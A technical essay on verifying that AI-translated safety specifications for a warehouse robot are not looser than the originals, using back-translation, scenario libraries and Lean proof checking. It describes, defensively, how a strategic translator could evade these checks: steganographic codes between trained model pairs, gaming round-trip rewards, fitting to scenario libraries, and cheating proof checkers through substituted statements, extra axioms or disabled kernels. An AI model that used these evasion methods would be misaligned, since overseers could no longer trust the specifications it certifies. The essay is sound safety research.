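Neither rule catches the loose map. Under that map a hidden zone counts as "empty", so the old state "empty and fast" has two refinements, "empty and fast" and "hidden and fast". Q permits both, so the old state is still permitted after translating back, as it was in the original. Leaving "hidden" off the map doesn't help either, because a hidden state then refines no old state, and Q's verdict on it can't affect any old verdict.

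The loose map can also make the check reject the right answer. Suppose the translator uses that map but proposes the cautious set, which forbids "hidden and fast". Under the "all refinements" rule, "empty and fast" translates back as forbidden although the original permits it, so the solver reports that the translation is too tight. An engineer who trusted the map would loosen the translation to let the robot drive fast through zones its sensors can't see.

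### From the formula to plain language

A round trip can end at the plain-language requirement instead of the old formula, since people usually have both. One model describes the new formula in English, and another compares the description with the requirement. In the warehouse example, the requirement is "move slowly when the zone is occupied", and the description might be "the robot must be slow when a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden". The difference is easy to notice because the requirement doesn't mention tags.

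*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this form of check in unusual detail. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal contract has a wrong index, so it describes the array without its last element. The back-translating model, which is not given the requirement, writes that the result contains all elements except the last. A judge model then compares the two English texts and reports the contradiction.

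Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, in four languages (Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). In the defective pairs, the requirement and the formal text no longer mean the same thing. All 182 defective Dafny contracts still pass the verifier. In nearly a third of the pairs, the researchers rewrote the formal text without changing its meaning, so a judge can't do well just by detecting edits.

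Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepted and the share of defective pairs it rejected. Their two-step check scored between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent, depending on the language. It beat a single call to the judge model by 4.2 to 6.0 points. That call included both texts and the same guidance about harmless rewrites and common mismatches.

Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful pairs, which helps because people stop reading alarms that are usually false. But catching defective pairs matters more for safety. Compared with the single call, the round trip raised the share of defective pairs caught from 92.3 to 94.5 per cent on Dafny, but lowered it from 95.9 to 88.4 per cent on Lean, where it missed nearly three times as many.

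Hiding the requirement from the back-translator helps catch defects. When Amster and colleagues let it see the requirement, the overall score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of defective pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. A model that knows a formula's intended meaning apparently tends to report that meaning.

The round trip's advantage over a single call also shrinks as the judge improves. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 per cent in a single call without the guidance. With the guidance, its single call came within a point of the round trip in every language. These comparisons used a variant of the round trip in which the judge also received the formal text, and that variant had done slightly worse with the main judge. Still, the results suggest that a good enough model can compare a short formula with a sentence directly.

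The benchmark provides less evidence about subtle loosening. In Isabelle, 92 per cent of the defective statements negate the correct one, as do 83 per cent in Rocq, and a negation is much easier to notice than a missing condition. Only 92 statements in the three mathematical languages replace "for every" with "there exists", a change that nearly always weakens them. A specification for a real site would also be far longer than these contracts and theorems, and an English summary of a long formula is more likely to leave something out.

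In an earlier comparison of three checks, the round trip scored lowest. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested the checks on machine-written Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance exam, with the model DeepSeek-V3 in every role. The round trip had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65. A direct judge scored 0.85, and a method that splits the problem into premises and conclusions and grades each one separately scored 0.92.

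A safety engineer might still rank the two checks differently. The round trip had 93 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall, against 73 and 100 per cent for the direct judge. If a "positive" is a translation that the check accepts, the round trip rejected half the good translations, but only 7 per cent of those it accepted were bad, compared with 27 per cent for the direct judge. That would make the round trip attractive where a loose specification could hurt somebody. In their discussion, however, Yu and colleagues describe the low recall as missed inconsistencies, which would make the round trip a poor safety check. Elsewhere they use "false positives" for bad translations that got through, which fits the first reading.

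Grading parts separately also has a weakness. Yu and colleagues noticed that two translators sometimes wrote statements whose final goal was "True", which needs no real proof. The part-by-part method occasionally accepted these vacuous statements because they contained conditions and a conclusion.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* presents Monty, a system that translates a formula back into English. A language model then checks whether each clause of the original appears in the back-translation, and vice versa. The model scores the match from −1 to 1, and Monty accepts the formula if the average of eight scores is at least 0.6.

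The check must compare in both directions to catch looseness, because an added condition can loosen a specification just as a missing requirement does. In one example, the English sentence applies whenever an index is valid, while the formula applies only when the index is less than the size of the list. The formula therefore doesn't cover insertion at the end of the list, so it guarantees less than the sentence does. Similarly, the added word in "Slow if a *tagged* worker is present" narrows when the rule applies.

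On the main set of 416 tasks, out of 541, 75.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's first answers were correct. When Monty chose among five answers and withheld doubtful ones, 91.6 per cent of the answers it returned were correct. For the larger GPT-oss, the figure rose from 85.3 to 92.8 per cent. Only part of this improvement comes from the round trip, because Monty also runs the code on test inputs and, if two likely formulas remain, asks the user about a case on which they differ.

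Taken alone, the clause comparison would rank a correct formula above an incorrect one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a direct judge, 61 per cent for a simpler round trip and 50 per cent for guessing. It was the best of the methods tested, but it is too weak to base a safety case on.

### From language to formula, twice

The remaining form avoids asking a model whether two English texts mean the same thing. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule x into a formula y₁, translate y₁ back into English as x′, and then translate x′ into a second formula y₂:

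x → y₁ → x′ → y₂

A solver decides whether y₁ and y₂ are logically equivalent, usually in under a second. If they differ, a model examines all four texts to diagnose which step went wrong. Another model call repairs that step, and the system redoes everything after it, for up to three rounds.

They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. The formulas used a fixed vocabulary for each area of law, which the researchers had prepared with AI help. The percentages below are the share of rules where the two formulas agreed.

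| Rules | Translator | Diagnosis by | Agreement before repair | Agreement after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT's diagnoses placed the error in the first translation in 83 per cent of traffic cases and 97 per cent of wildlife cases, regardless of where it was. Using Claude for the diagnosis alone raised agreement, roughly halved the number of model calls per repair on traffic rules, and cut it by more on wildlife rules. This shows that a better diagnosis helps, but it doesn't establish that using a second model does, because Claude also did well when it diagnosed its own translations. GPT's bias towards the first step also mostly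 disappeared when the researchers stopped telling it to check the steps in order.

Agreement between the formulas is some evidence of a faithful translation. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. It classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for about 16 per cent of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29 per cent of the rest. This model is unreliable on legal prose, and 16 per cent may be too high. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdict and found that 13 of the 14 that had passed were faithful and the other was wrong in one detail. Eight of the 11 that had failed were also faithful.

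The evidence is less comforting for looseness. The classifier labelled a reconstruction "weakened" if it seemed to demand less than the original, and it gave that label to 10.7 per cent of the rules whose formulas agreed and 9.7 per cent of the others. The classifier may be bad at recognising weakening, but these figures give no reason to think that agreement between the formulas rules it out.

The check can miss errors in the first translation because the solver compares y₁ with y₂, and both come after that translation. If y₁ omits a condition, an accurate description of y₁ omits it too, and so does an accurate formula for that description. Amrollahi and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. In the warehouse, the formula "slow if a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden" would become an English sentence with the same meaning and then the same formula again. If the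 last two steps were perfect, the formulas would match whatever errors the first step had made.

Agreement can still predict faithfulness, probably because some rules are hard to translate at every step, so a rule that causes errors in the later steps has often caused one in the first step too. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that no repair method could fix. In some, the vocabulary lacked a word that the rule needed, so the two translations picked different substitutes. Others had exceptions, nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else. The check is therefore useful for catching accidental errors, but a translator that drops a condition on purpose can write the rest so clearly that the later steps agree.

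Selecting for agreement could even encourage loosening. A formula with fewer conditions is easier to describe and to rebuild, and the vacuous specification "true" comes back unchanged. Three rounds of repair caused no visible loosening. In the runs where each model diagnosed its own translations, the number of agreeing translations rose from 258 to 378, while the share that had drifted stayed at about 15 per cent. But three rounds are very mild selection compared with training, which can reward a model for passing the check many thousands of times.

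### When the translator learns to pass

Researchers first saw clearly in image translation what such training can do. CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of picture into another, and its training includes a round trip. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, another turned the map back into a photograph, and both scored better when the result matched the original.

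The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof looked solid grey in the map. The first network had encoded the dots as colour variations too faint for people to see, and the second had learned to decode them. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about 1 per cent of the brightness range to the map, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it could, and compressing the map as an ordinary JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

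This can happen without either network intending it. Many photographs fit the same map, so a map with no hidden information isn't enough to recover the original photograph, but training still rewarded the networks for recovering it. The same problem arises when a revision to a world model merges states. Once "slow" and "fast" have become "moving", the meaning of the new specification no longer includes the old distinction. A translator rewarded for exact recovery could store that distinction in a comment, a variable name or the order of the clauses.

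Language models can develop codes of this kind too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models trained at Anthropic to put a language model's internal state into words. The *verbaliser* turns that state, a list of numbers, into English, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the numbers from the English. The researchers point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to what the numbers mean. They kept it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising departures from that style. The descriptions helped them audit Claude and usually had the right theme, but sometimes contained invented details.

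A pair can score well even when its descriptions are implausible. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports on a pair that began training with implausible descriptions. It recovered the numbers almost as accurately as a normal pair, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. In a similar system by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description identified the right internal state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the cycle worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

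Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for private codes directly, using artificial stories and marketplace listings so that the true content of every internal state was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser came to use false wording that its reconstructor relied on. In one case the wording concerned a fact that the internal state could not have contained, and the pair was using that part of the sentence only to carry other information.

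Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. To measure reliance on a claim, Dingeto changed only that claim and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. For the wording that carried codes, the share of claims the reconstructor relied on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Using an independent reconstructor had stopped the code from working. The new reconstructor was not simply worse at the job, because it still relied on true claims.

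It did not make the remaining text true. If a false claim has no effect on the reconstruction, neither reader penalises it. In a released system for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto could show that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of the specific claims. The test misses some real dependence, so the true figure is higher. Even so, the reconstruction evidently relied mostly on the gist, which a safety specification can keep while losing the one condition that matters.

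*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) describes the closest case to a specification translator, a small model trained to turn mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. During training, a separate model translated each result back into English, and the reward measured how similar this translation was to the original statement. Average similarity on unseen problems rose from 0.513 to 0.669 in one collection and from 0.422 to 0.561 in another.

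In this experiment the back-translator was frozen, so the pair could not develop a code together. But when the translator's supposed Lean output looked enough like ordinary English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original statement word for word, which earned a perfect reward however bad the formal text was. Shebzukhov also warns that empty but tidy formulas could score well. Nobody measured how often either happened or checked the formulas' meaning separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

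An easy precaution is to remove anything in the formal text that has no formal meaning. *FormaRL* (2025), another method for training translators, strips comments and metadata before a model judges whether the translation is faithful. It also requires the text to compile, which would have ruled out English submitted as Lean. A stricter version would rename the variables and rewrite the formula in a standard logical form before anyone translates it back. This would preserve the meaning but remove most hidden messages, much as JPEG compression removed the dots on the roof.

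### What a blind, independent reader restores

A back-translator is blind if it never sees the original specification, so it cannot simply repeat the formula's intended meaning. It is independent if it has not trained with the translator or learned from the same rewards, so the two do not share a private code. A back-translator that is both has to describe the formula by its public meaning, and comparing that description with the specification has a good chance of exposing an honest mistake, such as writing "tagged worker" for "occupied".

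Two models from different developers may still share a misunderstanding because they were trained on much of the same text. The check also becomes less independent if engineers train the translator on the reader's verdicts or keep resubmitting translations until the reader approves, since both select for errors the reader misses. In the tests by Amster and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of the defective Dafny contracts and 11.6 per cent of the defective Lean statements passed, which is too many if a translator can keep trying. The reader that judges the final translation should therefore not be used to train the translator.

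A strategic translator can get a bad translation past even a fresh reader, however well that reader reads. Suppose the revised model defines "occupied" as "the sensors detect somebody", and the new specification says "slow if occupied". A reader that receives only the formula will write "the robot moves slowly when the zone is occupied", which matches the original requirement almost word for word. Nothing is hidden in the wording, but the robot may still drive fast past a person behind a shelf whom the sensors miss.

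With the definitions, the reader can write that the robot must be slow when the sensors detect somebody and may be fast when the sensors are blocked. The formal round trip misses this when a loose map merges the hidden zone into "empty". But the requirement people wrote for the old warehouse never mentioned blocked sensors, so the judge has nothing to compare this with, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. If the translator also wrote the definitions, the reader can describe them accurately and still be wrong about the warehouse. And if the revised model gives untagged visitors a probability of zero, translating the specification in either direction will not reveal it.

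## Agreement on a shared library of scenarios

Engineers can also compare specifications by their verdicts on particular situations, even when the wording differs. A *scenario library* is a set of described situations, each with a verdict (permitted or forbidden) that people have agreed on. Every version of the specification has to reproduce these verdicts, much as a new version of a program has to pass the old version's tests. People can usually judge whether a robot should drive fast past a visitor more easily than whether a long formula is right, so a library can hold judgements that nobody has managed to state as a rule.

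### The scenarios need translating too

To check a translated specification, engineers express each stored situation in the revised model's variables, evaluate the specification on it, and compare the result with the stored verdict. A computer can do the last two steps. People easily overlook the first step, which can go wrong in the same way as translating the specification.

Suppose the old warehouse library contains the scenario "person present, robot fast", with the verdict "forbidden". Somebody rewrites it for the revised model as "tagged worker, robot fast". The new specification forbids that too, so the scenario passes, but nobody has tested what happens with an untagged person. If one AI system translates both the library and the specification, and it confuses "occupied" with "tagged worker present", it will make the same mistake in both, and the two translations will still agree.

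When engineers trust the correspondence map, they can replace each old scenario with all its refinements. For example, "person present, robot fast" becomes two scenarios, one with a tagged worker and one with an untagged person, and both keep the old verdict. A scenario in a large model may have too many refinements to list, in which case someone other than the translator should choose which ones to test.

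Engineers can also store situations in a form that doesn't depend on any one model, such as a video recording or a detailed description. *AutonomyLens* (2026) presents a workflow for testing autonomous systems in which each scenario is a version-controlled document. The document describes the system's task, its surroundings, anything else moving nearby, and difficulties such as gusts of wind or poor satellite positioning. Language models may draft these documents, but a draft is only a proposal until it passes validation and review.

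A program can check part of the conversion. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write one program to convert text files of test cases into values that a verifier could use, and another to convert those values back into text. They accepted the pair only if every test case came back unchanged. This exposes a conversion that drops something, but not one that adds something, such as one that turns "person" into "tagged worker" and back into "person".

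Re-expressing the scenarios can also show engineers that a revision has lost a distinction that mattered. If the revision merges "slow" and "fast" into "moving", the scenarios "person present, robot slow" and "person present, robot fast" become the same state with opposite verdicts, and no specification can reproduce both verdicts.

### What a thousand agreements prove

Suppose engineers draw n scenarios independently from some distribution, for instance by picking recorded crossings at random, and the new specification reproduces every verdict. Let p be the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a scenario from that distribution. The chance that all n agree is

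(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be below δ. So, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. After 1,000 agreements, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 0.3 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million scenarios.

Agreement on a shared library of scenarios limits how often the verdicts disagree in the distribution the scenarios came from, but not how often a robot will end up in a situation where they disagree, because a planner searches for good plans wherever the specification permits them. Suppose the loose formula is "slow if a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden", and "untagged person, robot fast" makes up 0.2 per cent of the distribution. There is about a 13.5 per cent chance that 1,000 scenarios include no such case, and then the loose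 formula passes. A planner that minimises travel time has to slow the robot down for tagged workers but not for untagged visitors, so it will choose routes through the visitors' entrance, and a situation that made up one scenario in 500 may then arise on most trips.

If a policy makes no situation more than ρ times as common as it was in the library's distribution, the probability of encountering a situation where the verdicts disagree is at most ρp. For a robot that behaves much as before, ρ may be close to 1. When a planner searches the whole permitted set for an advantage, nothing keeps ρ small, and in this example it could approach 500.

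The derivation also assumes that the translator settled on its specification before anyone sampled the scenarios. A translator that has seen the library could forbid each of the library's forbidden scenarios individually and permit everything else. It would get a perfect score, but the engineers would learn nothing from that score about any other situation. Training a translator on the library can have the same effect less obviously, since the training rewards whatever reproduces the stored verdicts.

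### What executable tests catch

Researchers have tried this kind of check on a large scale with AI-written specifications for programs. Each scenario is an input and an output, and the verdict is whether the output is correct for that input.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 problems from programming contests, with specifications for Verus, a verification system for Rust. An AI coding agent wrote most of the specifications, and experts reviewed them. The researchers generated positive cases, which pair an input with the right output, and negative cases, which pair it with a wrong one. The median problem has about 270 positive cases and 2,610 negative ones. To get plausible wrong outputs, the researchers asked a language model for five subtly flawed versions of each program and used a standard tool to make small edits to the code. When these methods produced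 too few wrong outputs, they altered the right outputs directly.

Only the negative cases can catch a postcondition that is too loose. Xie and colleagues built a tool, Post2Exe, that turns a postcondition into a program they could run on each case. It found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output, even though experts had already checked for this fault during construction. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. Its postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8.

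Post2Exe can convert 85 per cent of the postconditions, and people have to review the rest, such as those that range over infinitely many values. Vempaty and colleagues point out that it also misses any requirement that no test exercises.

Agarwal and colleagues graded AI-written specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They used the site's official tests along with "hacks", which are inputs that contestants find to break one another's programs. The agents could see only three sample cases for each problem, all of which a correct specification should accept.

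Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6 per cent when Agarwal and colleagues counted only the cases a specification should accept, but on 57.8 per cent when they added the cases it should reject. A library made up mainly of permitted situations would therefore make a loose specification look better than it is. Looseness doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because some of the added cases are invalid inputs, and a specification that wrongly accepts an invalid input guarantees too much rather than too little.

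GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that execution had shown to be wrong, or about a quarter. The comparison favours execution because it leaves out any errors that only the judge would have caught. A different or newer judge might do better. But an engineer who relied on this judge alone would have accepted those 49 specifications, each of which fails on a concrete case a computer can produce.

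In both benchmarks the original requirement was in English. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of a revised world model because it starts from formal specifications. The team, at the company Asymptotic, restated 1,007 VeriContest specifications in the language of its own verifier. A conventional program translated 768 and AI agents translated the other 239. The team then ran the translations on VeriContest's positive and negative cases, and 658 reproduced every verdict.

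The tests couldn't settle the other 349. In 169 cases the test run couldn't finish, and in 134 the formula contained a condition that the check could not enumerate. An AI agent reviewed all of the 169, but only 20 of the 134 and 20 of another 44 that had no tests. It found no translation that was wrong or weakened. That is encouraging, although it is a company's account of its own product, and it leaves 138 specifications that nobody tested or reviewed. By the bound above, 20 clean reviews out of 134 are compatible with an error rate of up to 15 per cent in that group.

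The scenarios in this work needed little translation because a list of integers means the same thing in both languages. Scenarios for the two warehouse models would need more, because "person present" means something different in each.

### Scenarios that separate two translations

A solver can't directly compare specifications written in different vocabularies, but it can find a scenario where two candidate translations disagree, because both use the revised model's variables. For example, the wordings "be slow if the zone is occupied" and "be fast only if the zone is empty" lead to translations that differ on only one state, in which the zone is hidden and the robot is fast. Engineers can then ask people whether the robot may drive fast into a zone its sensors can't see, instead of asking them to compare two formulas.

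Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, worked out how many such questions are needed. A set of scenarios is enough to distinguish N non-equivalent candidates if every pair of candidates disagrees on at least one scenario. The smallest such set has between log₂ N and N − 1 scenarios. For the four specifications consistent with the warehouse's old one, the two scenarios "hidden and slow" and "hidden and fast" are enough, and this is the minimum because log₂ 4 = 2.

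Their example is a rule for the keys to a secure laboratory. Only researchers should be able to enter, but the existing rule merely requires each employee to have at least one key that doesn't open the lab. There are four possible repairs, including one that takes away all the employees' keys. Two scenarios are enough to choose among them because each of the four combinations of answers leads to a different repair. But this also means the user will end up with one of the repairs even if all four are wrong, which matters for safety. Extra scenarios could reveal that none of the four fits.

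The same problem arises when one AI system writes all the candidates. If they all permit "untagged and fast", the scenarios that tell them apart need not mention an untagged person.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system that can handle hundreds of candidate formal versions of a requirement. The team tested it on 218 real requirements, including some for a medical ventilator and an aircraft autopilot. Language models proposed up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement. ARTEMIS then asked the user about a short sequence of events that about half the remaining candidates allowed, so either answer would eliminate about half. One autopilot requirement had nine candidate readings of when the aircraft must pull up, and three questions were enough to choose one. No requirement took more than 11 questions, while an earlier system,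 LTLTalk, needed up to 93.

The researchers had a simulated user answer these questions, always according to an expert's specification. They also added the experts' specifications to the candidates, so a correct specification was always available, although the language models alone had found none within 1,000 attempts for about 14 per cent of the requirements. Real users make mistakes, and when each answer halves the candidates, one wrong answer can eliminate the correct specification. If a user has an independent 5 per cent chance of answering each question wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in 11 answers is about 43 per cent.

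The nearest evidence from real users is about ordinary programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied 15 programmers using a system called TiCoder. It runs AI-written tests on several candidate programs, picks a test that splits them as evenly as possible into passes and failures, and asks the programmer whether that test matches what they want. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), the programmers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The study was small, but having people read the formal statements instead looks worse. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that 86 programmers judged incorrect assertions about code accurately only 49 per cent of the time.

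TiCoder also lets the user answer "undefined" for a test that lies outside what the program should handle. A scenario library could offer the same option for scenarios in a hidden zone, which the old specification doesn't cover. Engineers would then know that they need a decision from people.

### Testing the library itself

When a translated specification reproduces every verdict in the library, either the translation is good or the library is weak. Huang and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in their own tests. Engineers have several ways to make the second explanation less likely.

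The simplest is to hold some scenarios back, so that the translator never sees them. Even a secret library wears out if the translator can keep trying. Suppose the translator may submit up to k specifications and learns only that each one failed, until one passes. Its list of attempts is then in effect fixed in advance, and adding up the risks for the whole list gives

p ≤ ln(k/δ) / n

With 20 attempts and 1,000 scenarios, the bound rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, a modest increase. It rises much faster if the translator learns which scenarios it failed, since it can then adjust its specification to each of them. Engineers should therefore report only an overall pass or fail on the held-out scenarios, and replace any scenario whose contents they reveal. But keeping the scenarios secret does not stop the planner from seeking out situations that were rare in the library.

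An opponent addresses that problem more directly by searching for situations that a particular translation gets wrong. The Codeforces hacks are such scenarios, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. In the warehouse, the opponent could run the planner on the new specification and collect the situations in which the robot gains time, since those matter most if the specification is loose. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) considers using language models to generate new cases.

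People still have to judge each new situation in a warehouse, because there is no checking program for it like the one Codeforces has for each problem to decide whether an output is right. An opponent that shares the translator's training may overlook the same situations as the translator.

The third precaution measures how well the library detects loose specifications. Engineers deliberately weaken a specification, for example by dropping a condition or relaxing an inequality, and check whether the weakened copy fails any scenario. The cautious warehouse translation forbids three states, so it has three smallest weakenings, each permitting one of those states.

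| Scenarios in the library | Copy permitting "tagged, fast" | Copy permitting "untagged, fast" | Copy permitting "hidden, fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person present, robot fast", rewritten for tagged workers only | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The same scenario, rewritten for both kinds of person | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Both kinds of person, plus a new verdict on hidden zones | Caught | Caught | Caught |

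A solver should confirm that each copy is weaker, by finding a state that the copy permits and the original forbids. It also helps to include rewrites that preserve the meaning, because a library that rejects one of them has a fault. Amster and colleagues required Dafny to prove each such rewrite of their Dafny contracts equivalent to the original. They also discarded any rewrite whose postcondition Dafny could prove false, since that would have made the equivalence proof worthless.

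The engineers should make the weakened copies from a specification that the translator did not write, such as one that a program computes from the old specification and an independently checked map. Suppose they instead start from the translator's own proposal, and it is the loose formula that already permits "untagged and fast". They can then weaken it only by also permitting "tagged and fast" or "hidden and fast". A library with just those two scenarios catches both copies and scores 100 per cent, but it misses the fault in the proposal itself.

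### Coverage and the old vocabulary

Designers of driving tests face a similar difficulty, because the situations that cause accidents are rare in ordinary traffic. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, bases its claim of coverage on the categories of situation it includes, not on the number of miles or scenarios. Its designers selected 100 representative scenarios for each driving configuration. They show that the selection includes every type of manoeuvre by the test car and every combination of the other road user's manoeuvre and relative position. They added 27 near-accidents based on collision reports. They then varied the details of the scenarios in simulation to look for rule violations by a driving system, and found them in most of the scenarios.

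Covering every combination ensures that the library includes situations that random sampling would probably miss. The designers also tried three alternative ways of formalising the rules and found that the choice significantly affected the results. So even when the scenarios are fixed, changing the formal rules can change which behaviour counts as a violation.

The weakness of this argument is that a library can cover only the categories somebody has thought to list. The old warehouse model has four states, so four scenarios cover it completely. But if engineers rewrite each one as a single scenario in the revised model, they cover at most four of its eight states. With more work on the old scenarios, engineers can also cover untagged people, because the map counts them as people, but they can't cover hidden zones, because nobody ever gave a verdict on those.

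Old verdicts can even mislead. The old library permits "zone empty, robot fast". Suppose engineers find that a shelf was blocking the sensors in some of the recordings behind that scenario. The revised model should describe those recordings as "zone hidden, robot fast", but their stored verdict is still "permitted". The cautious translation now fails the library's test, while one that treats hidden zones as empty passes. Yet the people who gave the verdict believed the zone was empty, and never agreed to let a robot drive fast where it couldn't see. Whoever re-expresses an old scenario has to check what those people knew when they judged it, and withdraw the verdict if the new description includes a fact that might have changed their minds.

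## Machine-checked proof that the new specification is not looser

A proof can cover every state of the revised model, including states that nobody thought to put in a scenario library. It does this by comparing the new specification directly with the old one through the correspondence map c.

### The obligation

The *no-loosening obligation* is the statement that everything the new specification permits corresponds to something that the old one permitted:

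for every s′ in Q, there is an s in P such that c(s′) = s

Suppose that c is total, meaning that every revised state has an old counterpart. Then the obligation holds exactly when Q lies inside the faithful translation c⁻¹(P), the set of revised states whose counterpart is in P. If the obligation holds, then any s′ in Q has its counterpart c(s′) in P, so s′ is in c⁻¹(P). Conversely, if Q lies inside c⁻¹(P), then the counterpart of every s′ in Q is in P, which is the obligation.

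Enlarging a permitted set never shrinks the set of plans the verifier can certify, so Cert(Q) ⊆ Cert(c⁻¹(P)). Any plan that passes against the translator's Q would also pass against the faithful translation. If c is right, a translator that has met the obligation cannot have made any plan easier to certify.

In a small model, a program can check each state, as the "some refinement" comparison does. In a larger one, a solver can work on the formulas instead. The old warehouse formula is "not (occupied and fast)", and the map defines "occupied" as "tagged worker present or untagged person present". Substituting the definition gives "not ((tagged or untagged) and fast)". The solver then searches for a state that satisfies the new formula but violates the expanded old one. For the loose formula, it finds "untagged and fast". If no such state exists, many solvers can output a proof for a separate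 program to check.

The search may never end when variables, such as distances, can take infinitely many values. Engineers should therefore require the translator to supply the proof, and reject any translation without one. They will reject some good translations this way, but they won't accept a loose one.

### What the translator must not control

A proof checker's result depends only on the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless, learned in training to produce whatever passes, or set out to deceive. If a check misses 5 per cent of loose proposals, submitting twenty of them gives about a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. But a false statement has no proof, so no number of attempts to prove one will succeed unless the checker has a bug.

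The translator can still try to change which statement gets proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious rather than honest, and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes one file, the *challenge*, which contains the statement with its proof left blank. The other party submits a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator accepts the submission if the two statements and all the definitions they use match exactly, and if the proof uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks each step.

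Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Comparator to grade five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They list the kinds of cheating it blocks, most of which have an equivalent in the warehouse. A strategic translator could prove the obligation for a smaller set than the one it proposes, redefine P to include every state, add an axiom that untagged people never occupy a zone, or switch off the kernel's check. Comparator checks the statement and its definitions against the trusted copies, and Adamczewski and Bloom allow no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator also builds the submission in a sandbox and replays the whole proof through the kernel from scratch. They still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, though Comparator can run several independently written kernels, so a bug in one need not let a false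 proof through.

Faster tools give weaker protection. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service with a tool that rejects a proof if it proves a different statement or uses extra axioms. To save time, the tool does not check that every declaration reached Lean through the normal route, so a submission that inserts unchecked declarations can get an invalid proof accepted. The tool is probably good enough for a translator that only makes mistakes, but a strategic translator calls for Comparator or something as strict.

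Comparator can also let the submitter fill in definitions, but Reservoir's *Comparator* warns that this is easy to abuse. Its example asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the submitter's choice, which is meant to be "true" or "false". The submitter can instead choose the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Similarly, if a translator could fill in c, it could give every revised state the counterpart "empty and slow", and the obligation would then hold even for a Q that permits all eight states. So c belongs in the challenge. Letting the translator fill in Q is much less risky, since the obligation must still hold for whatever it writes. But the engineers must make sure the verifier later uses the same Q, or the translator could prove the obligation for one set and have its robot certified against another.

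The revised model is harder to handle, because the challenge has to import the model's definitions, which the translator may also have written. Comparator's guarantees hold only if everything the challenge imports is trustworthy. They also require that nobody has already compiled the submitted files on the same system, since Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. The translator could instead submit the revised model as plain data, such as a list of variables and their possible values, for a trusted program to convert into Lean.

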